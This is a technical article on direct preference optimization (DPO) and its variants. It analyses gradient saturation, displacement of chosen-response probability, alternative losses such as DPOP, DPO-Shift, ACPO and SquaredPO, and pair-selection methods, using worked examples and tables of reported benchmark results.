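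In experiments with plain gradient descent on the HelpSteer3 dataset, the average log-ratio gap on held-out pairs rose from 16 at β = 0.0005 to 152 at β = 0.0025, then fell to 12 at β = 0.3. These β values apply to that optimizer and learning rate. AdamW partly hides the effect because it rescales small gradients.

In the same runs, at β = 0.075, the median held-out pair had a log-ratio gap of 19, which corresponds to a weight of 0.19. At the 95th percentile, the gap was 68 and the weight was 0.006. So a minority of pairs had saturated almost completely, at least among those the model had not trained on.

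Kruzhilov proposes dividing the loss by β, so that β controls where pairs saturate without also shrinking the first update. With plain gradient descent, this has the same effect as dividing the learning rate by β. Kruzhilov doesn't claim that it produces better models, but it does make losses easier to compare across values of β. In two UltraFeedback runs with the standard, undivided DPO loss, one with β = 0.01 and the other with β = 0.02, the validation losses were nearly identical, but one model had moved about three times as far from the reference in KL divergence, and the AlpacaEval 2 win rates differed by about 14 points.

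β-DPO, a method from 2024, changes β during training to suit the data. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, quote its win rates for fixed values of β:

| Pairs | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small reward gap | 43% | 37% | 33% |
| Large reward gap | 7% | 28% | 31% |

For pairs with a large gap, a small β worked far worse than a larger one, which suggests that saturation of easy pairs is not the main problem. A larger β may help because it saturates these pairs sooner, reducing their influence, and keeps the model closer to the reference. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) also reduces the influence of easy pairs and increases that of hard ones, based on a reward model.

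### Target margins and squared losses

Another option is to require a margin of at least μ by using the loss −log σ(m − μ). The weight becomes σ(μ − m), so it falls to 0.5 at margin μ instead of at zero. *APLOT* (2025) analyzes this change for reward models, and the algebra is the same for DPO. With μ = 2, the weight is 0.88 at margin 0, 0.5 at margin 2 and 0.047 at margin 5. The weight still declines exponentially, but the decline starts at a margin two units larger.

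A target that suits some pairs may be impossible for others, because two responses that share many tokens have few places where their probabilities can separate. Fan and colleagues tested SimPO's target γ on Pythia-2.8B. For small-gap pairs, the win rate rose from 3.2% at γ = 6 to 49.5% at γ = 1, while for large-gap pairs it stayed between 30% and 32%. They conclude that the right γ depends on the gaps in the data. But they also used β = 2 for the small-gap pairs and β = 10 for the large-gap pairs. The target gap per token is γ/β, so at γ = 6 it was 3 for the small-gap pairs and 0.6 for the large-gap pairs. A gap of 3 requires the chosen response's tokens to be about twenty times as likely on average as the rejected response's, so the low win rate at γ = 6 could be due to β as much as to the data.

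IPO (identity preference optimization) replaces the sigmoid-based loss with the squared distance between the log-ratio gap and a target, 1/(2β). At β = 0.1 the target is 5, and the derivative of the loss with respect to the gap is −10 at gap 0, −2 at gap 4 and zero at the target. The gradient shrinks linearly instead of exponentially, but a pair at its target still gives none. Dissimilar pairs still reach the target first, because the speed depends on ‖δ‖². If updates from other pairs push a pair's gap past the target, IPO narrows it again, with a gradient that grows with the distance from the target. An easy pair can therefore regain a large influence on the batch, with a gradient that now favors its rejected response.

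### ξ-DPO

ξ-DPO also uses a squared loss, but it stops pulling once a pair passes the target. Like SimPO, it has no reference model. With a_w and a_l for the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected responses, it measures their separation by

(a_w − a_l) / |a_w + a_l|

which always lies between −1 and 1. The loss is the squared shortfall from a target ξ, after a function called LeakyReLU has made the gradient almost zero for pairs beyond ξ. Averages of −0.8 and −1.2 give a separation of 0.4/2 = 0.2, while −0.5 and −1.5 give 0.5. With ξ = 0.35, only the first pair has a substantial gradient.

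Fan and colleagues set ξ from the separations that the starting model gives its training pairs. They use the 95th percentile when a strong reward model built the dataset and the 99.9th when a weaker one did. At the start, ξ-DPO therefore mutes at most about one pair in twenty. These are the reported length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent:

| Starting model | DPO | IPO | SimPO | ξ-DPO |
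| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 40.2 | 35.9 | 43.8 | 47.1 |
| The same, with a stronger reward model's labels | 51.9 | 40.6 | 55.6 | 57.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 20.3 | 22.3 | 30.2 | 33.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 70.4 | 62.6 | 72.4 | 75.4 |

ξ-DPO beat SimPO by 1.9 to 3.3 points. AlphaDPO, which adapts SimPO's target during training, did better still in the second row, with 58.7. The larger lead over DPO can't all come from handling saturation differently, because SimPO and ξ-DPO also drop the reference model and divide by response length. IPO trailed DPO in three of the four rows, so removing the sigmoid isn't enough by itself.

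### Does a vanishing gradient just mean the pair has been learned?

Any loss that stops at a target gives small gradients near it, so the remaining pairs get more of the update. Fan and colleagues' ablation is good evidence that this does little harm. When they replaced LeakyReLU with a function that gives pairs beyond ξ exactly zero gradient, the win rate barely changed, from 57.5% to 57.2%. When they removed the function altogether, so that the loss pulled those pairs back, the win rate fell to 21.7%, below the 24.0% of the model before preference training.

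Removing saturation from DPO also causes problems. As β approaches zero, Kruzhilov's rescaled loss becomes linear and gives every pair the same weight, however well the model already separates it. Those runs were less stable than any with a positive β. Rafailov and colleagues' unweighted objective had a similar flaw and made summaries degenerate into repeated words.

Saturation still wastes computation. A batch in which 28 of 32 pairs have saturated takes as much computation as any other but provides roughly as much useful training signal as a batch of four. Developers can avoid some of this waste by using the implicit reward gap to select pairs before training.

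The more serious objection is that DPO treats a pair as learned once its margin is large. A large margin only means that the gap between the two responses has widened, which can happen through a shortcut such as response length, or while the chosen response loses probability. For example, if training lowers the chosen response's log-probability from −40 to −90 and the rejected response's from −42 to −142, the margin at β = 0.1 is 5. The chosen response is now e⁵⁰ times less likely than before, but the pair's gradient weight is only 0.0067, so it does almost nothing to restore that probability.

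## Changing the loss to protect the chosen response

DPO gives the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses the same weight. Many alternative losses weight them differently, which can decide whether the chosen response gains or loses probability. Yuan and colleagues write the update for a general loss of this kind as d_w g_w − d_l g_l, where d_w and d_l are the weights that the loss gives the two gradients. With learning rate η, one step has these effects:

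change in chosen log-probability ≈ η( d_w‖g_w‖² − d_l⟨g_w, g_l⟩ )

change in rejected log-probability ≈ η( d_w⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − d_l‖g_l‖² )

If both weights are positive, the chosen response keeps or gains probability as long as

⟨g_w, g_l⟩ ≤ (d_w/d_l)‖g_w‖²

and the rejected response doesn't gain any as long as ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ ≤ (d_l/d_w)‖g_l‖². In DPO both ratios are 1. Raising d_w/d_l makes it easier for the chosen response to rise and harder for the rejected one to fall.

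Take the earlier pair with ‖g_w‖² = 4, ‖g_l‖² = 9 and an inner product of 5. DPO lowers the chosen response's probability because 5 is more than 4. A ratio above 5/4 = 1.25 reverses the fall, but above 9/5 = 1.8 the rejected response rises too. This table keeps d_l at 1 and leaves out the learning rate:

| d_w/d_l | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (DPO) | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 1.25 | 0 | −2.75 | +2.75 |
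| 1.5 | +1 | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| 2 | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| 5 | +15 | +16 | −1 |

The gap grows more slowly as the ratio rises, and past a ratio of 4 it shrinks, because each extra unit of d_w raises the chosen response by 4 but the rejected one by 5. DPO lowers the chosen response only when the inner product exceeds ‖g_w‖², which is also the condition under which extra weight on g_w raises the rejected response more than the chosen one. So to first order, protecting the chosen response always leaves a smaller gap.

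*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the range of acceptable ratios the disentanglement band, which narrows as the two gradients become more alike. In the example, the band runs from 0.25 to 9 at an inner product of 1, from 1.25 to 1.8 at 5, and from about 1.48 to 1.53 at 5.9. If a loss uses one ratio for a whole dataset, that ratio is unlikely to fall within the band for many very similar pairs.

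### Adding an SFT term

The simplest remedy adds a reward for the chosen response's log-probability:

loss = −log σ(m) − λ log π(y⁺|x)

This adds λ to d_w and leaves d_l unchanged, so the ratio becomes 1 + λ/(βσ(−m)). At β = 0.1 and margin zero, λ = 0.025 gives a ratio of 1.5, well inside the band for the example pair. But the ratio rises to 3.1 at margin 2 and 38 at margin 5. The preference gradient shrinks as the pair saturates while the weight on the SFT gradient stays constant, so late in training the model is mostly imitating the chosen responses. If the two gradients stayed the same, the gap would stop growing at a margin of about 2.4.

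CPO (contrastive preference optimization) combines an SFT term with a DPO-like loss that has no reference model. RRHF and SLiC-HF instead combine the SFT term with a loss that drops to zero once the chosen response scores far enough above the rejected one. From then on, d_l is zero and only the SFT term remains.

Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B with all three on the Reddit summaries, and the chosen responses' log-probability rose consistently. They used λ = 1, which is large. Added to DPO at β = 0.1, it would give a ratio of 21 before any margin has built up. In the experiments by Chen, Wu and colleagues, CPO often reached or passed the upper edge of the band, and both responses became more likely. That is a poor outcome for safety training if the rejected response is a list of burglary tools. (In the refusal study, though, an SFT term did prevent the drop in refusals.)

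### Penalizing a fall below the reference

Pal and colleagues proposed DPOP to fix the displacement they saw with pairs that differ by few edits. As Yuan and colleagues write it, the loss is

−log σ( m − λ · max(0, log π_ref(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁺|x)) )

When the chosen response is at least as likely under the trained model as under the reference model, the penalty is zero and the loss is the ordinary DPO loss. If it becomes less likely than under the reference model, the ratio d_w/d_l jumps from 1 to 1 + λ/β.

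Because the penalty sits inside σ, it also stops a displaced pair from saturating. In the earlier example at β = 0.1, the chosen response's log-probability fell from −40 to −90 while the margin reached 5, so DPO had almost stopped updating the pair. With λ = 0.1, DPOP subtracts 0.1 × 50 = 5 from the margin, which brings it to 0. The gradient weight then returns to 0.5, and the chosen response's gradient has twice the weight of the rejected one's.

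Yuan and colleagues used λ = 50, which at β = 0.1 makes the ratio 501, so the penalty acts more like a hard floor than a gentle correction. The chosen log-probability rose in their DPOP runs too. Unlike an SFT term, the penalty stops pushing up the probability of the chosen response once it reaches the reference probability, so it should do less harm when the chosen responses are mediocre.

### Giving each response its own loss

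Some losses weight the two gradients separately instead of using a shared margin. DIL-BCE, a loss derived from imitation learning, weights the chosen gradient by d_w = σ(−z_w) and the rejected one by d_l = σ(z_l), where z_w and z_l are the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities since the reference model. Both weights start at 0.5. If the chosen log-probability has fallen by 5 and the rejected one by 13, the weights become 0.993 and about 0.000002, so training mainly raises the chosen response's probability and barely lowers the rejected one's. DPO would still weight both gradients equally. On Mistral-7B, Chen, Wu and colleagues found that DIL-BCE lowered the rejected responses' probability without lowering the chosen responses' probability much.

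SPPO (self-play preference optimization) uses a squared loss for each response, with a target of 1/β for the chosen log-probability and −1/β for the rejected one. In the runs by Yuan and colleagues, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely, as intended. They explain this with the ratio

d_w/d_l = (1/β − log π(y⁺|x)) / (1/β + log π(y⁻|x))

which is above 1 because log-probabilities are negative. But 1/β is very large in practice. At 1/β = 1,000 and log-probabilities of −40 and −42, the ratio is only 1.09. That would protect a few borderline pairs, so something else probably contributes to SPPO's good curves.

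### DPO-Shift

Instead of raising the weight on the chosen gradient, Yang and colleagues lower the weight on the rejected one. Their loss multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a number f between 0 and 1:

−log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − f · β log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) )

The ratio d_w/d_l is 1/f, so the example pair needs an f below 0.8. But they recommend values close to 1, and f = 0.95 would only slow the fall, from −1 to −0.75 in the units of the first table.

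A theorem in the DPO-Shift paper compares one step of DPO-Shift with one step of DPO. At the start of training, when both losses have the same gradient weight, DPO-Shift's change in the chosen response's log-probability minus DPO's is proportional to (1 − f)⟨g_w, g_l⟩. For the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, the difference is proportional to (1 − f)(⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − ‖g_l‖²). So DPO-Shift makes the chosen response more likely than DPO does whenever the inner product is positive, but it usually produces a smaller margin.

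In the earlier UltraFeedback measurements, the mean of ‖g_l‖² was about 5.4 times the mean inner product, so for every unit of log-probability that the chosen response gains over DPO on average, the rejected response keeps more than five units that DPO would have removed. This holds for one step on each pair separately, and pairs with long gradients dominate the averages. For the 28.6% of pairs whose inner product wasn't positive, a smaller f doesn't help the chosen response and can reduce its gain, so f at or above 1 would be a better choice for dissimilar pairs.

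Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B on two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Capybara-preferences. They either kept f fixed or moved it linearly between a lower value and 1 during training. On Llama 3-8B, DPO-Shift made the chosen responses more likely than DPO did, but slightly fewer test pairs had a positive margin. They also report that DPO-Shift can beat DPO on MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn questions, and that it consistently won their own head-to-head comparison.

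### ACPO

In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adjust the rejected response's weight while training vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They argue that similar pairs are especially common with these models because both responses often name the same objects correctly. When DPO lowers the probability of those shared words, the model may rely on what usually appears in text instead of what the image shows.

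With r_w and r_l for the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, the loss is −log σ(r_w − α r_l). The coefficient α is

α = (r_w − τ) / r_l,  with τ = 0.1 × (number of tokens in both responses)

and training treats it as a constant when computing gradients. Huang and colleagues recompute it for each batch and clip it to between 0.3 and 0.95, so the ratio d_w/d_l stays between about 1.05 and 3.3. For example, if r_w = 10, r_l = −20 and the responses have 250 tokens in total, τ is 25 and α is 0.75. (They describe the target as a log-probability advantage of 0.1 per token. But the rewards already include β = 0.1, so it is really 1 per token.)

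They explain the benefit as a penalty that relaxes once the model reaches the target. Judging from the formula, this relaxation seems to do little. When α isn't clipped, r_w − α r_l equals τ, and a τ of 25 gives a gradient weight of about 10⁻¹¹, so the pair has already stopped training. Before the model reaches the target, α stays at 0.95 if the rejected reward is negative, which is the same as DPO-Shift with f = 0.95.

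The bigger difference probably comes early in training, while the rejected reward is still positive. At that stage α is negative before clipping, so clipping raises it to 0.3, and a ratio of 3.3 lets both responses gain probability. This is an inference from the formula. Because α applies to a whole batch, individual pairs can still be short of the target when it relaxes.

The experiments used the 8B and 14B versions of InternVL3 and about 320,000 proprietary pairs. On the 14B model, DPO's chosen reward rose at first and then fell to about +2, while ACPO's stayed near +10. DPO's rejected reward ended near −25 and ACPO's near −20, so ACPO suppressed the rejected responses less but had a slightly larger margin. DPO's final chosen reward of +2 means the chosen responses were still more likely than under the reference model, so DPO did not cause displacement by the before-and-after definition.

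POPE is a test of whether models report objects that aren't in the image. Higher scores are better:

| InternVL3 model | Before | DPO | DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | ACPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14B | 88.48 | 86.89 | 89.00 | 89.22 |
| 8B | 88.80 | 86.85 | 86.87 | 89.32 |

For the 14B model, a constant factor of 0.95 was almost as good as ACPO, even though it raised the chosen reward only about half as much. For the 8B model, it was no better than DPO. ACPO also raised the 14B model's score on MM-IFEval, an instruction-following test, from 0.480 to 0.570, while DPO reached 0.500.

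The data suited a method that protects chosen responses. For the image descriptions, GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses while seeing the image. The model being trained wrote the rejected ones, often without the image or by continuing from the start of the chosen response. Raising the probability of the chosen responses therefore partly means copying a stronger model. Huang and colleagues also report that Gemini rated ACPO's answers above those of every other method, but they gave Gemini the chosen responses as the gold standard, which favors the method that imitates them most closely.

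### Dividing by length

SimPO divides each response's log-probability by its length, so d_w/d_l equals the rejected response's length divided by the chosen one's. If the rejected response has 150 tokens and the chosen one has 100, the ratio is 1.5. Dividing by length partly offsets the larger gradient that a longer response tends to have.

Length is only a rough proxy for gradient norm. A 150-token response would have a gradient 1.5 times as large as a 100-token response if all the token gradients pointed the same way, but only about 1.22 times as large if they were unrelated. When the chosen response is longer, the ratio drops below 1 and the chosen response's probability is more likely to fall.

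Length normalization does not protect the chosen response when both responses are the same length, as in the most similar pairs, such as the two proofs that differ by one sign. In the Reddit runs by Yuan and colleagues, the average log-probability per token of both responses still fell under SimPO and IPO, which their software also normalizes by length.

### Dividing by gradient norm

Yuan and colleagues also propose normalized preference optimization, which divides each gradient by its own length. The update is then proportional to

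g_w/‖g_w‖ − g_l/‖g_l‖

This sets d_w/d_l to ‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖, or 3/2 for the example pair. The chosen response changes in proportion to ‖g_w‖(1 − cos) and the rejected one in proportion to −‖g_l‖(1 − cos), where cos is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. Since a cosine can't exceed 1, to first order the chosen response never falls and the rejected one never rises. Both changes shrink to zero as the gradients align, so the model learns little from pairs with very similar responses. Yuan and colleagues give the formula but no experiments.

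Chen, Wu and colleagues derive the same ratio by finding the point in the band that tolerates the largest fluctuations, and they use it in a method called reward calibration, which rescales the gradients without changing the value of the loss. If r is the current ratio and r* = ‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖ is the target, the method multiplies the chosen gradient by √(r*/r) and divides the rejected one by the same number. For DPO on the example pair, this scales the chosen gradient by 1.22 and the rejected one by 0.82. The chosen response then gains 0.8 instead of losing 1, the rejected one loses 1.2 instead of 4, and the gap grows by 2 instead of 3.

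Computing both gradient norms exactly would require extra backward passes, so Chen, Wu and colleagues estimate them from the output layer or the last trainable adapter. This added about 0.4 hours to an 11-hour run on Mistral-7B. They also smooth the ratios over many training steps with a moving average, so each pair's correction depends partly on earlier pairs.

The amount of smoothing made no clear difference. On Pythia-2.8B, the average benchmark score was 28.85 with a momentum of 0.5, which averages over only the last few steps, and 28.86 with 0.999, which averages over roughly the last thousand. DPO without calibration scored 26.91. If a nearly constant correction works as well as a quickly changing one, a well-chosen fixed ratio, as in DPO-Shift, might be enough.

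They trained on UltraFeedback and on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. In their plots, calibrated runs more often lowered the rejected response while preserving the chosen one, usually after a short initial phase. These are average scores on six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics:

| Model | Loss | Without calibration | With calibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 24.26 | 36.44 |
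| Mistral-7B | SimPO | 36.36 | 36.37 |
| Mistral-7B | DIL-BCE | 36.39 | 36.34 |
| Mistral-7B | DDRO | 16.53 | 36.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DPO | 44.80 | 45.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SimPO | 45.52 | 45.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DIL-BCE | 43.72 | 45.05 |

The 12-point gain for DPO on Mistral-7B is poor evidence of how calibration affects an ordinary DPO run. The uncalibrated model scored 22.70% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing gives about 25%. Its scores on three benchmarks also match those of the uncalibrated DDRO model to two decimal places, although DDRO is a different loss. Yet the uncalibrated DPO model scored 37.6% on grade-school mathematics, as well as the models without this problem did. A failed run or an evaluation error seems more likely than displacement to explain its low scores.

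Where the uncalibrated model already worked well, calibration mostly gained less than half a point, while the standard errors on some benchmarks were around 3 points. The results on open-ended questions in AlpacaEval 2.0 were more encouraging. Calibrated DPO on Pythia-2.8B had a 70.6% win rate against the baseline, while calibrating DIL-BCE gave 51.4%. But Pythia-2.8B was trained at a learning rate more than 300 times that of Mistral-7B, which may have made plain DPO unusually easy to improve on.

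### Leaving out the shared tokens

Another approach changes the gradients instead of their weights. In the GPT-2 experiment, the gradients of "positive" and "negative" opposed each other, and the identical words around them made the two responses' probabilities move together. Yuan and colleagues therefore suggest sparse preference optimization, in which the model learns a score for every token and the loss counts only tokens whose score passes a threshold. A penalty keeps the number of counted tokens small.

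For the two proofs, an ideal mask would keep only the differing sign. In the earlier calculation, that token gained 0.8 while each shared token after it lost 0.06. Masking the shared tokens keeps the 0.8 gain and removes the losses, at least if each position has its own adjustable scores. In a real network, the update to the sign could still affect the other tokens.

Yuan and colleagues didn't test this design either. The mask trains on the same loss as the model, so it could learn to pick tokens that are easy to separate instead of those that make one response better. It also isn't clear which tokens to keep when the two answers are unrelated, such as the curry and the salad, because their quality may depend on the whole text.

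### Replacing the KL penalty

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, go back to the RLHF objective from which DPO comes. They replace its KL penalty with a more general one, which for each prompt adds up

π_ref(y|x) · f(t),  with t = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)

over all responses y. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives the KL divergence. For suitable f, the same derivation as before leads to the loss

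−log σ( β f′(t⁺) − β f′(t⁻) )

where t⁺ and t⁻ are the probability ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, and f′ is the derivative of f. Earlier work required f to be convex. Pipano and colleagues show that this isn't necessary. If f′ has a limit as t approaches zero, the derivation works exactly when that limit is minus infinity, which ensures that the best model gives every response some probability.

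They then prove that the loss would be the same if the penalty covered only the responses in the dataset. This formalizes the underspecification of DPO, because such a penalty lets probability move freely to responses outside the data. If one of those responses has a higher reward than both responses in the pair, the best model under this limited objective moves probability towards it until the penalty on the pair's responses stops this.

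How far the responses' probabilities fall depends on where f has its minimum. For DPO, f(t) = t log t, which has its minimum at t = 1/e, so both responses end up at 37% of their reference probability or less. Pipano and colleagues call f displacement-resistant if its minimum is at t = 1 or above. Their method, SquaredPO, uses f(t) = (log t)²/2, which has its minimum at t = 1.

The optimum can be calculated by setting f′(t) equal to minus the reward shortfall divided by β, where the shortfall is how far the response's reward lies below the best reward outside the dataset:

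| Shortfall divided by β | t under DPO | t under SquaredPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.35 |

So even with SquaredPO, the chosen response loses probability if a better response exists outside the data. Pipano and colleagues say that their condition is necessary but that they haven't shown it to be sufficient.

In practice, SquaredPO is DPO with a separate β for each response, equal to β/t. The argument for SquaredPO is that this protects the chosen response, because its β grows as its probability falls. But the rejected response's β grows in the same way. Suppose the chosen log-probability has fallen by 2 and the rejected one by 6, with SquaredPO's setting of β = 0.01. The chosen response's β is then 0.07 and the rejected response's is 4.03, so the quantity inside σ is about 24, compared with 0.04 for DPO. The gradient weight is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹,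 so the pair effectively stops contributing to training. Some of the protection may therefore come from SquaredPO saturating very early.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Reddit summaries for four epochs. GPT-4 compared the trained models' summaries with those of the original model:

| Epochs | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
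| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoids the damage that DPO does over several epochs, but it barely improves on the original model at any point. After one epoch, the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 29.2% for SquaredPO and 29.6% for DPO, and the MT-Bench scores were 7.924 and 7.925. These results use untuned settings for SquaredPO, so it might do better with tuning.

The chosen responses still lost probability on average, but much less than under DPO. With DPO, 99.6% of the chosen responses that fell in the first epoch kept falling in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% for SquaredPO. For Qwen2-0.5B on UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.6% and 1.6%. In the Llama run, only 10.9% of the chosen responses that fell in SquaredPO's first epoch fell again in its second. Most of them therefore recovered some probability, which early saturation alone doesn't explain. The recovery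 may come from pairs whose chosen response had fallen further than the rejected one, because the chosen response has the larger β in those pairs.

### When the chosen response is not worth protecting

Every loss above is meant to counter a fall in the chosen response's probability. Whether such a fall is a problem depends on where the response came from. According to Yuan and colleagues, the chosen response should become more likely, or at least not less likely, when a stronger model wrote it or when it is a human demonstration of a task such as mathematics or coding. They consider the right behavior unclear when both responses come from a model still in training.

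For example, suppose a model's answers to the chickpea question usually score 8 out of 10, and a dataset pairs a curry scored 7.5 with a salad scored 7.4. An SFT term trains the model towards the curry, which is worse than its usual answer. DPO uses only the comparison, so the model can learn whatever made the curry slightly better and still produce its own recipes. Preventing the curry from losing probability to those recipes would make the model worse.

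Weaker suppression of the rejected response matters most when that response is dangerous. A ratio above the band makes both responses more likely, so a developer who wants a model to stop giving harmful instructions has to check the log-probabilities of the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones. Checking the margin isn't enough, because it can grow while the rejected response becomes more likely, as it does in the example at a ratio of 2.

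## Selecting, ordering and separately treating pairs

Developers can also keep the DPO loss as it is and change which pairs they train on. Some researchers keep pairs with a large gap between the two responses, others keep pairs with a small gap, and both report better models. These findings may not conflict, because "gap" can mean a difference in a judge model's scores, a reward model's scores, implicit rewards or log-probabilities, and a pair can have a large gap by one measure and a small gap by another.

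### Evidence for large gaps

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* split UltraFeedback into three difficulty levels by the gap between the judge model's scores, drew 5,000 random pairs from each, and trained Llama-3-8B on each set with ordinary DPO. The trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose with the gap.

In *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise. They generated four images for each prompt, scored each image with the reward model ImageReward, and compared training on different choices from the six possible pairs. Training on the pair with the largest score gap worked fastest and best, training on the pair with the smallest gap improved the model slowly, and training on all six pairs fell in between.

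These experiments vary the quality of the chosen response as well as the gap. In an example from Chen, Lin and colleagues, four images score 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05. The pair with the widest gap has scores of 0.9 and 0.05, and the pair with the narrowest has 0.07 and 0.05, so the chosen image is the best of the four in the first pair and the third best in the second. Pan and colleagues found that better chosen responses help even when the gap is constant, so the quality of the chosen images could explain part of the result.

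Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, warn that difficult examples harm the model. As *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* describes their method, SelectiveDPO, it ranks pairs by validation DPO loss and drops the hardest. Since the loss for one pair is −log σ(margin), this is the same as ranking pairs by implicit reward margin and keeping the large ones. (Qi and colleagues describe the method differently, as favoring a large "policy margin" and low uncertainty in a reward model.)

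Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, argue for large gaps with a convergence theorem. They count a pair as large-margin if its reward difference and the model's own preference between the responses both exceed a threshold. The theorem bounds the gradient of the DPO loss during training, and one term of the bound is proportional to

1 + μγc

where γ is the share of large-margin pairs, μ is how often training samples them compared with uniform sampling, and c is a negative constant. With γ = 0.2 and c = −0.8, uniform sampling gives 0.84, and sampling these pairs three times as often gives 0.52, so the bound is tighter. But the theorem as printed restricts μ to values below 1, which means sampling large-margin pairs less often. At μ = 0.5 the term is 0.92, which is worse than uniform sampling. The stated conclusion needs μ above 1.

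Even then, a small gradient doesn't mean the model is good. The constant c depends on σ(m)σ(−m), the curvature of the loss, which is small at large margins. So large-margin pairs speed up convergence partly because their loss is nearly flat.

### Evidence for small gaps

Qi and colleagues keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gap, which they compute from a Llama-3 model that has already gone through preference training and its SFT predecessor. They then use this tenth to train a different model, Tulu 3 8B after SFT. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent:

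| Dataset | Random 10% | SelectiveDPO's 10% | Smallest-gap 10% | All pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHP | 16.6 | 16.6 | 17.9 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 19.6 | 17.5 | 20.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 17.5 | 16.7 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 18.6 | 18.1 | 19.9 | 18.7 |

The selected pairs beat a random tenth of the data by about one point on each dataset. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* reports standard errors of 0.7 to 1.8 points for similar AlpacaEval results, so no single difference is convincing, but the selected pairs scored higher in all four comparisons. A random tenth also came within about 1.3 points of the full dataset or beat it, so most of the data efficiency doesn't come from the selection rule.

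The method takes less time overall. On Skywork, scoring, selection and training took 83 minutes, excluding the time to prepare the scoring model, compared with 126 minutes for training on all pairs. But small subsets can lose coverage. When Qi and colleagues trained reward models on Skywork, accuracy on reasoning questions was 0.84 with all pairs, 0.63 with a random tenth and 0.61 with the selected tenth.

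It's also unclear whether the selected pairs have gaps near zero. The ranking uses the signed gap, so pairs in which the scoring model scores the rejected response higher come first. If that model disagrees with more than a tenth of the labels, every selected pair has a negative gap. Some of these pairs may correct the model's mistakes, and others may be mislabeled. Qi and colleagues justify the selection by saying that the gradient weight is highest at a gap of zero, but this is true only among pairs with gaps of zero or more. That weight is also based on the scoring model, while the model about to be trained gives every pair a weight of 0.5.

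### Combining two gaps

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, argue that both sides can be right because they measure different things. In the derivation of DPO, the best possible model has an implicit reward gap equal to the true reward gap. The distance between the two therefore shows how much the model still has to learn from a pair. Their score is

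alignment potential = |reward model's gap| − |implicit reward gap|

so it is high when the reward model sees a large difference between the responses and the language model sees little.

For each measure, they selected the top 40% of pairs, about 24,000, and trained mainly with SimPO. Selecting pairs by a large reward-model gap alone or by a small implicit gap alone beat selecting 40% at random, and selecting by the combined score did best. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the combined score beat random selection by 2.5 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and by 4.7 points on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. On Gemma-2-9B-IT, the only other model tested, the margins were 6.2 and 7.1 points.

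The implicit gap here is SimPO's, because DPO's is zero before training. It is β times the difference in average log-probability per token, so it depends on which response the starting model gives the higher average. Under SimPO, a pair with a large gap in favour of the chosen response starts out saturated, so this selection rule has a direct benefit. The benefit is less obvious for DPO, though Huang, Wu and colleagues report an advantage there too.

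β also sets the relative weight of the two parts of the score. Suppose one pair has a reward-model gap of 3 and a log-probability gap of 0.2 per token, and another has gaps of 2 and 0.05. At β = 2.5 the scores are 2.5 and about 1.9, so the first pair ranks higher. At β = 10 they are 1 and 1.5, and the order reverses. Developers therefore have to tune β for ranking pairs.

The absolute values in the formula guard against wrong labels. In one example, the reward model rated an incorrect answer 6.2 above the correct one, while the language model rated the correct one 5.5 higher. With signed gaps, the pair's score would be 6.2 + 5.5 = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average for the signed version. With absolute values it is 0.7, below that version's average of about 1.3. Huang, Wu and colleagues also used GPT-4 to check the top 10% of pairs under each version, and its judgments matched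 the labels notably more often for the absolute one. These results are a reason to worry about the signed ranking that Qi and colleagues use.

### Selecting pairs by their gradients

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, start from an external score q that developers want to raise, such as how closely a text matches one user's style. They estimate how much a DPO step on a pair raises the model's expected score. At the start of training, the estimate is proportional to

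q⁺(‖g_w‖² − ⟨g_w, g_l⟩) + q⁻(⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − ‖g_l‖²)

where q⁺ and q⁻ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. The brackets are the one-step changes in the two log-probabilities.

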